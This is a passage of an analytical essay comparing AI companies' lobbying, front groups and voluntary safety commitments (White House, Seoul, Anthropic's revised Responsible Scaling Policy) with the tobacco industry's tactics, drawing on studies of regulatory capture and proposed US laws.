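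Unlike the tobacco companies in their campaign against the ASSIST programme, OpenAI acted in its own name. A judge could also narrow its demands, and no document has emerged showing that it intended to frighten anyone. The effect on a small organisation may still be similar, because it has to find and pay a lawyer whatever the other side intended.

### Money on the side of regulation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, pays for advocacy too. It has given millions of dollars to Public First Action on condition that the group does not spend the money on elections, Sledge reports. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the group in 2025 to campaign for AI safeguards. It is a 501(c)(4), like Build American AI, and has its own associated super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million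 to that super PAC network.

Anthropic announced its donation publicly, so Public First Action fits the definition of a front group less well than OpenAI's coalition does. But its other donors are as hidden as Build American AI's. The condition on Anthropic's money also restricts less than it appears to, because a group that receives millions for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on elections. Transformer criticised Public First Action for presenting itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was a company worth $380 billion.

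A company can also have a commercial reason to favour regulation. Calfee argued that cigarette makers might sincerely want rules that restrained their rivals, and critics suspect Anthropic of a similar motive. Stronger safeguards would also cost Anthropic money, so its support for them is not obviously self-serving. But Anthropic's exemption from Adam's Law shows that a company may favour regulation in general and still negotiate over the parts that affect it.

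When Leading the Future's leaders launched the network, they told the *Wall Street Journal* that they were answering "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down. Much of the AI safety movement does depend on a few rich donors. The best known is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives through the foundation Coefficient Giving and was an early investor in Anthropic. A non-profit that relies on one such donor should answer the same questions as a smokers' rights group about who sets its agenda and whether it could survive without that donor's money.

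The votes on data centres suggest, though, that donors did not create the public's unease about AI. But those votes are not an endorsement of the safety groups, because someone who votes against a data centre over its noise or water use may have no opinion about how the government should test AI models. A safety group that counted such voters as supporters would be making the same mistake as Build American AI.

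## Are AI companies' voluntary commitments like the cigarette code?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by an AI company about safety or conduct that is not itself legally binding. Most have the same weakness as the cigarette makers' 1964 advertising code, because the companies can rewrite or abandon them and face no set penalty for a breach. But some cover much more important matters than the code's rule on how old people in advertisements could look. California, New York and the European Union have also made parts of these commitments compulsory, whereas the cigarette code helped the industry avoid a government rule.

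### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-made pictures and sound, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

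The promises at first covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could release a weaker model without testing it and still keep its promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the companies also said they would follow the promises only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

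In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House promises. The others included Samsung, xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu.ai of China. The core commitment is for each company to have a safety framework, a document describing how it will recognise dangerous abilities in its models and what safeguards it will then add.

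Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

| Promise | Who wrote it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | The White House, with the companies' agreement | Nobody | No penalty |
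| Seoul commitments (2024) | Governments and companies, for a summit | Mainly the companies themselves | No penalty |
| Anthropic's framework (February 2026 version) | Anthropic | An Anthropic officer, plus a yearly outside review of procedures | An internal investigation; Anthropic may tell the public |

A company that misleads the public can still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission, which tried to put warnings in cigarette advertisements in 1964, has acted against companies such as DoNotPay and Air AI for unsupported claims about AI. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites these cases as evidence that old consumer protection law already applies to AI. But the commission would find it harder to show that a safety framework was deceptive if the company had always said it might change the framework.

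### How well did companies document their promises?

Wang and colleagues assessed whether the 16 companies had kept their promises to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, quoting the original text in each. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions, including whether a company advances privacy and whether it protects children. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The whole team then settled any disagreements.

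The two researchers had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about three-quarters. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording. If two careful readers of the same documents disagree that often about whether a company has kept its word, the company can easily dispute an accusation that it hasn't.

The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent and Google at 77 percent. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for advanced AI, had the six highest scores.

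Companies did best on labelling AI-made pictures and sound, averaging 92 percent. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce pictures or sound and mostly got the points anyway. The eight that did still averaged 84 percent, higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. No company got full marks, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The companies also did badly on the promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, averaging 34 percent.

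Judging by the individual indicators, companies seem to have been most willing to publish information that helped sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### Why a good score is not good conduct

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments asked companies to report publicly, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights, since the details could help a thief. The low score for security may therefore exaggerate the problem.

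Scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Yet Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it.

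Researchers could judge the cigarette code more directly than AI companies' commitments because it covered advertising, and Richards and colleagues could compare 32 years of advertisements with its text. Much of what AI companies promised happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each part. They also want companies to say what they changed because of the commitment, since some would have tested their models anyway.

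An earlier check gave similar results. A year after the first promises, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. She found evidence of testing, labelling and safety research, but less evidence that the companies shared information or let outsiders report flaws.

The scores describe companies at the end of 2024, and a more recent assessment is harsher. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed, although xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments.

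The two studies used different questions, so the grades do not show that companies got worse. The index also relied mostly on public documents, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risks, and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

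### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original framework went further than the White House commitments by specifying when the company had to stop. It set out levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and release, whereas the cigarette code had no clause that could have stopped a company from selling cigarettes.

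On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with a new version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company promised to maintain its existing safeguards but moved many of the stricter ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main reason was that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

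Anthropic (2026) also said that the levels had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

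Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the declaration could force the company to pay for expensive safeguards or pause.

These are serious arguments, but most were foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic already had competitors then, and it knew that the higher levels might need government help. It also acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals pressed on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had to keep it under those conditions. One can see this as honest advance notice, or as evidence that the promise lasted only while it was easy to keep. Similarly, Lorillard left the cigarette code once the code made it harder to compete.

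The promise had also been weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. A later version broadened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

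Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly has the lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safeguards. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which Anthropic considers likely. The company would also judge for itself which situation it was in.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it would grade itself on. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which the public would otherwise know little about. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They preferred an honest account of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic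 would be "grading its own homework".

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Admitting that a promise was broken is better than pretending it was kept, but it gives people little reason to rely on the next one.

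### Changes at other companies

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. By July 2026 the safety index's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The other companies may not have been following Anthropic, since they were all under the same competitive pressure.

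A similar change happened with military work. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. There may be good arguments for helping a democratic country's armed forces, but the companies changed their public rules when the work became attractive, and nobody outside could hold them to the old ones.

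### The critics' statement and a six-week delay

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". They also accused it of racing to build AI that can improve itself, which Anthropic warns could escape human control.

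The non-profit Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) observes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they rarely agree about AI. Their agreement shows that distrust of Anthropic is broad, but they would probably disagree about what it should do instead. Some signatories run or founded other AI companies.

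The word "quietly" is unfair to the February decision, because Anthropic announced the new policy and published its reasons. The charge better fits the earlier period, when the company let people believe that its promise to pause was firmer than it was.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said the delay was not a response to a security incident. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable.

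Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is the best evidence that a company may slow down without a rule requiring it. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when its safety work is good enough to end it. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though other news may have affected the price.

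Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic was willing to do so in November, although in February it had declined to promise that it always would be.

### Promises about young users

Cigarette companies ran campaigns such as "Think. Don't Smoke" when criticized for selling to children. Under similar pressure, AI companies have made promises about children. The White House commitments included a promise to protect children but did not define it. Wang and colleagues point out that it could mean anything from blocking images of child abuse to monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

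OpenAI went further in 2026 with a child safety blueprint. Josh Golin of the advocacy group Fairplay, who had also refused to join OpenAI's child-safety coalition, responded on 8 April in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). He called the plan a set of "half-measures" meant to quiet public anger, and said it failed to address children's emotional attachment to chatbots, sexual role-play, suicide or violence against others. He wanted OpenAI to stop obstructing state laws that would hold it accountable.

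The Tobacco Institute's booklets for parents had similar gaps, since they avoided addiction and disease. But Golin's statement is a short press release from a campaigner, and a plan that leaves out some harms may still prevent others. His suspicion about state laws proved partly wrong. In August OpenAI endorsed the California bill that became Adam's Law. The law's age checks and parental controls had been in the company's joint ballot measure with Common Sense Media, so in California a promise about children became a legal duty within a year.

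We cannot tell from Golin's statement or Wang and colleagues' scores whether such safeguards work. A parental control protects nobody if parents do not switch it on, and an age check fails if children can easily get round it. Researchers tested the cigarette companies' shop programmes by sending teenagers to buy cigarettes. They could test an age check similarly, by seeing whether teenagers can open an adult account. To find out whether children are safer, they would also need to compare harm before and after a change, or between children with and without the safeguard. The companies have much of the information this requires, so independent researchers would need access to it.

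The same problem arises with education. In the White House commitments, companies agreed to help teach and train students and workers to benefit from AI. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company supported such initiatives, not what pupils learned. A company can pay for a respected course in hundreds of schools without finding out whether it works there, as Philip Morris did with Life Skills Training. A company that pays for lessons about AI also has an interest in whether they cover its own products' risks.

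### Would these promises bind a company?

The history of the cigarette code suggests several tests for any industry's promises, the first being whether an outsider could recognise a breach. The White House commitments mostly fail this test because phrases such as "advancing privacy" have no agreed meaning. Anthropic's old levels were more precise, but the company found that it could not tell whether a model had reached them. In its new policy, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model is safe. This is more flexible, but Anthropic acknowledges that one company may accept an argument that another would reject.

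The AI companies' promises restrict more important things than the cigarette code, which let companies advertise as much as they liked. Pausing a model or protecting its weights from theft could prevent serious harm and would cost a company a lot of money. But the promises that companies have weakened are the ones that would have cost them the most.

Outside monitoring has improved, mainly at Anthropic. In 2026 the company let researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examine its internal data and interview its staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. A company that wanted only good publicity might have preferred to keep that private. Anthropic has also placed evaluators inside the company with employee-like access. Cigarette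 makers never gave health researchers comparable access, and their internal papers became public mainly because of lawsuits. But Anthropic invited METR and could decide not to do so again.

The company also largely judges its own conduct. An Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy and approves decisions about developing and releasing models. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and can report it to someone other than the officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. The February policy required outside review of a risk report only in certain circumstances, none of which applied to Anthropic's models at the time. Robert Meyner, the cigarette code's administrator, had more formal independence, though his powers did not last.

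An AI company that breaks its framework faces no fine. It can also change the text, usually with less trouble than Lorillard had in leaving the code. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company. Anthropic issued three further versions between April and the end of May 2026. But it must publish each new version and record what changed, so critics can compare them, whereas the cigarette companies dismantled their code's enforcement quietly.

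### A way to delay the law, or its first draft?

Voluntary promises can give legislators a reason to wait, and the cigarette industry's allies in the Senate used its new code that way in 1965. The White House AI commitments were also a stopgap until regulation, and more than three years later Congress had still not passed a general law on advanced AI.

This does not show that the promises caused the delay. Anthropic blames the delay on a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth, and the AI investors behind Leading the Future have spent heavily to keep regulation light. The best evidence would be legislators or lobbyists citing a company's promises as a reason to reject a particular bill, as tobacco's supporters did in 1965. An archive of AI companies' internal documents might also show whether executives made the promises to help defeat such bills.

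There is better evidence that laws drew on companies' promises. Anthropic says the principles behind its framework and others helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. All three require developers of advanced AI to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but Williams and Freund also describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for these rules. They say SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, similar in content to the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes.

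A law of this kind fixes one of the main defects of a voluntary framework, because a company can no longer stop publishing one, but it may not fix the others. If the law lets a company choose its own safeguards and sets no minimum, the company can still weaken them by rewriting its framework.

Legislators wrote the commitments to plan and report into law more readily than the promise to pause. Anthropic does not list a duty to pause among the requirements of these laws, and Amodei was still asking for one in November 2026. He proposed that the government block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. His proposal is close to the promise Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, except that it would also bind the company's competitors.

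This is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February and with Calfee's argument about rules that restrain rivals. Williams and Freund had criticised Anthropic for not pressing hard enough for regulation if it really believed that no company could act alone, and Amodei's proposal partly answers them. However, the Center for AI Safety says that the company has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's conduct when Congress negotiates the details of a bill will be better evidence than an essay.

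Promises can also delay a strict law while shaping a milder one. The mild 1965 labelling law, for instance, was close to what the chairman of R.J. Reynolds had asked for. Whether a law based on companies' promises is a success therefore depends on what legislators would otherwise have passed, which is usually hard to know.

In 2026, the federal government relied on voluntary cooperation under an executive order that let developers give it limited access to advanced models for a short time before release, so that officials could check for threats to national security and cybersecurity. BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for businesses, argued in June that accountability requires more than such a review, including standards, openness and independent evaluation. It wants industries to set up independent bodies to provide these, and it has an obvious interest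 in that arrangement. But its distinction between review and accountability is sound, because a company can show officials a model without promising to act on what they find.

On 12 June, soon after the order, the government used export controls in response to concerns about what Anthropic's latest models could do in cyberattacks. The arrangement may therefore be less voluntary than it looks, since a company that refuses to cooperate may expect officials to use other powers. Cigarette companies likewise made their largest concession, an offer to stop advertising on television, when a regulator was about to act. But this kind of pressure depends on who is in office, and a company cannot tell in advance what will satisfy those officials.

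By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to replace much of the companies' voluntary commitments with law. Transformer reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. As Amodei wanted, none would override stronger state laws. The 1965 labelling law, by contrast, had stopped states from requiring health warnings in cigarette advertisements. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it at once, companies would work mainly under state laws and their own promises until the middle of 2028.

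## How far does the comparison between tobacco and AI hold?

AI companies have used some of the tobacco companies' tactics, including a front group and promises they can later change. Researchers and journalists who compare the two industries disagree about what else the industries have in common. Some think AI companies are copying the tobacco industry's habit of demanding more evidence before anyone acts. Others think AI companies have found a new tactic, stressing how dangerous their own products could become. Both groups have to infer the companies' intentions, mostly from public statements.

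### Counting tactics in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms AI companies use for regulatory capture, in which public policy comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The list draws partly on studies of the tobacco, oil and drug industries. Its five categories are direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over markets, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

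The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most frequent categories were influence over knowledge and debate, and evasion of the law. Evasion includes disputed readings of copyright and privacy law as well as breaches. The most common argument for light rules was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

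Birhane and colleagues write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs". They also conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency, but that conclusion needs evidence beyond these figures.

The figures also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Of the 100 articles, 75 came from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from articles that researchers had shared with one another because they were about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of those 25 articles but in only 3 percent of the Reuters ones.

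Lobbying is more common than this coverage suggests. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, though most of them worked on other issues too. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Reporters at summits hear speeches about innovation and national advantage but seldom see private meetings, so public arguments would dominate this kind of coverage even if companies put most of their effort into lobbying. The Reuters articles also stop in March 2025, five months before Leading the Future launched.

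The coding required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. One mechanism was a government "adopting industry framing", but a news story can rarely show whether a minister who worries about competitiveness got the idea from a company. The list is therefore more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a measure of what the industry does.

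Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had earlier interviewed 17 experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. People close to the process therefore noticed much more lobbying than Reuters reported.

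Yet most of these experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so heavy lobbying alone does not count as capture. The interviews were in January and February 2024, when there were few outcomes to judge. The experts might answer differently after the super PACs and the new state laws.

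### Denying danger or advertising it

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the more familiar comparison, with the "deny and delay" playbook that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used to postpone regulation by insisting that the evidence was not yet good enough. It illustrates this with two texts for readers to tell apart: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI safety bill.

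The resemblance is weak evidence, because anyone who honestly finds a case unproven will use similar words. Casper and colleagues make a stronger point about disclosure. A prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and it did not disclose those ties. A later note said only that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of one camp.

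Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch, argues almost the opposite in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In his view, tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives draw attention to future catastrophe. He says this focus makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the executives' extinction warning in September 2023, praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

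Kayser-Bril is wrong that AI companies do not ask for more research. They can ask for patience while warning of disaster. During the debate on that Californian bill in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in a letter that the "nascency" of the science of testing AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes the letter and a similar statement by OpenAI.

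The warnings have also helped the companies' opponents. Tanglis and O'Grady quote the executives' statement about extinction to argue that the case for regulation should be obvious. California and New York have since passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks. If the executives talked about catastrophe to avoid regulation, this partly backfired, although it may still have drawn attention away from discrimination and other present harms.

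Yew and Judge offer a more careful version of the argument, which concerns safety work instead of warnings. Companies describe their safety tests as rigorous enough for the public to rely on but too new to write into law. Both claims favour voluntary standards, and company funding for outside research on testing can strengthen both claims. Yew and Judge argue that a measure can protect people and also weaken the case for a law. The 1964 cigarette code did both, though it protected people much less. They do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies developed them to avoid regulation.

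### Sincere and useful

A warning can be sincere, and even true, and still benefit the person who gives it. Kayser-Bril observes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models in March 2023, but that none of them then paused. This does not settle whether they were sincere, because someone who wants every company to stop may see no point in stopping alone. Anthropic made that argument when it dropped its own promise.

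Critics also suspect that large companies stress danger to get rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. This motive came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and one expert thought such barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

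Accusations of regulatory capture can be self-serving. The LessWrong forum post *reverse regulatory capture* describes companies that complain of capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some of these complaints, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later helped to fund Leading the Future.

A company's response to a specific, costly rule is better evidence of its sincerity than its speeches are. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive of it in private. A company that warned of a danger and then quietly lobbied against a workable rule to prevent it would deserve the suspicion that Kayser-Bril extends to the whole industry.

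### What the differences change

Researchers have no archive of AI companies' internal documents like the one that lawsuits opened for tobacco. This weakens claims about why a company acted more than claims about what it did. For example, the emails that OpenAI's child-safety coalition sent were misleading whatever the company intended. The lack of documents is not a sign of innocence either. Before the 1990s, anyone who suspected that cigarette companies valued youth programmes mainly for political reasons was right but would have struggled to prove it.

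Lawsuits may narrow the gap. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* mentions a newly unsealed court filing against Meta alleging that sex trafficking was endemic on Instagram. The filing presents one side's allegations and concerns a social network, so it is no substitute for an archive on AI lobbying.

Unlike tobacco, AI has large benefits and many uses. A cigarette company that fought an effective smoking law was protecting sales that caused disease. An AI company that opposes a rule may be protecting its profits, a valuable medical use, or both, so we can infer less about its motives from opposition alone. The benefits also weaken the case for excluding AI companies from policymaking, as the tobacco treaty recommends for tobacco companies. Health officials want people to stop smoking altogether,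 but officials regulating AI have no general aim of reducing its use, and they need the companies' technical knowledge.

Many organisations that lobby on AI are not AI developers. Tanglis and O'Grady found more than 1,000 organisations lobbying on AI in 2025, including the American Hospital Association and Walmart. A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic tool has different interests from the company that built it. But a product's benefits do not excuse hiding who pays for a campaign.

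Some of the disputed harms of AI lie in the future, whereas the Surgeon General's committee had already found that smoking caused lung cancer in men by the time American cigarette companies adopted their advertising code. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which uses tobacco as one of its case studies, separates AI harms by the strength of the evidence. It lists scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations as established harms. It lists large job losses, AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and loss of human control as risks with growing but still unclear evidence. The evidence on hacking has become stronger since the report was published.

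A company that asks for more evidence about the less certain risks may therefore simply be unsure. The request is harder to excuse when the harm is established, or when the company holds the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that governments should start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks. A company that says too little is known, but also opposes rules that would let outsiders find out more, is behaving much as Philip Morris did when it fought the disclosure of cigarette ingredients.

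AI companies disagree in public more than cigarette companies did. Anthropic, for example, funds a campaign for regulation through Public First Action. One company's conduct is therefore weaker evidence about the whole industry. Evidence that OpenAI misled charities does not show that Google would, and a super PAC's advertisements do not represent the views of every developer.

The difference is one of degree, though, because tobacco companies sometimes disagreed and competing AI companies cooperate where their interests coincide. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds disagreed about Proposition 188, for example, while OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hired lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025. One congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company's public statements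 are therefore worth comparing with the positions of the trade associations it belongs to.

Finally, governments want AI to advance. American politicians from tobacco states protected cigarette makers, but no government treated smoking as a race it had to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how governments and companies now argue that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead in AI. When a government weakens a rule, it may be pursuing its own ambitions, so a weak rule is poor evidence that companies captured policy.

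The two explanations can overlap. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies urged officials to avoid regulation so that the United States could win a race with China. Some people have also worked in both government and the AI industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped Mistral.

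In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. That match alone does not prove that Google's lobbying produced the exemption, since independent programmers had their own reasons to want it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that agreement between a rule and one group's wishes does not prove capture.

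Tran and colleagues also examined 2,664 public comments on federal AI policy to see whether businesses were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, so the study gives little support to the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators. But the study left out short comments and mass campaigns, so it would have missed the large number of comments that tobacco companies solicited against the workplace smoking rule.

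### What would show tobacco-like intent

The most telling evidence of a parallel would resemble the 1991 memo in which Philip Morris judged a youth programme by the laws it prevented. For example, an AI company might rate a safety framework or a child-protection campaign by the number of bills it had helped to stop, without seriously trying to find out whether it protected anyone. Both the rating and the failure to check matter, because a company's lobbyists will keep track of bills even if its engineers care about safety.

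Private forecasts that contradict public ones would also be strong evidence. Philip Morris staff admitted among themselves that their dire predictions about smoking bans rarely came true. A similar case in AI would be a company telling legislators that a testing requirement would drive it out of the state while its own staff expected to comply cheaply.

Instructions to conceal a sponsor would show intent more directly than the concealment itself. Outsiders know that OpenAI's name was missing from its coalition's emails, but not whether someone deliberately left it out. *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions a more serious case, an AI-generated news site, apparently funded by an AI company, that focused on discrediting critics. Payment records could confirm who funded it, and messages to its editors could show whether the company chose the targets.

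A single damaging memo would rarely be enough to show what a company did. The tobacco archive contains many rejected drafts and consultants' sales pitches, so an investigator would need to know who approved a plan, whether the company paid for it, and what happened next. Documents could also count in a company's favour, for example by showing that it privately pressed for the same strict rule it supported in public.

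If AI companies' internal files are ever opened, they may contain less incriminating material than the tobacco archive does. Company lawyers know that internal papers damaged the cigarette makers, and they can advise staff to keep sensitive discussions out of writing. The absence of incriminating memos would therefore be weaker evidence of good faith than it would have been in 1991.
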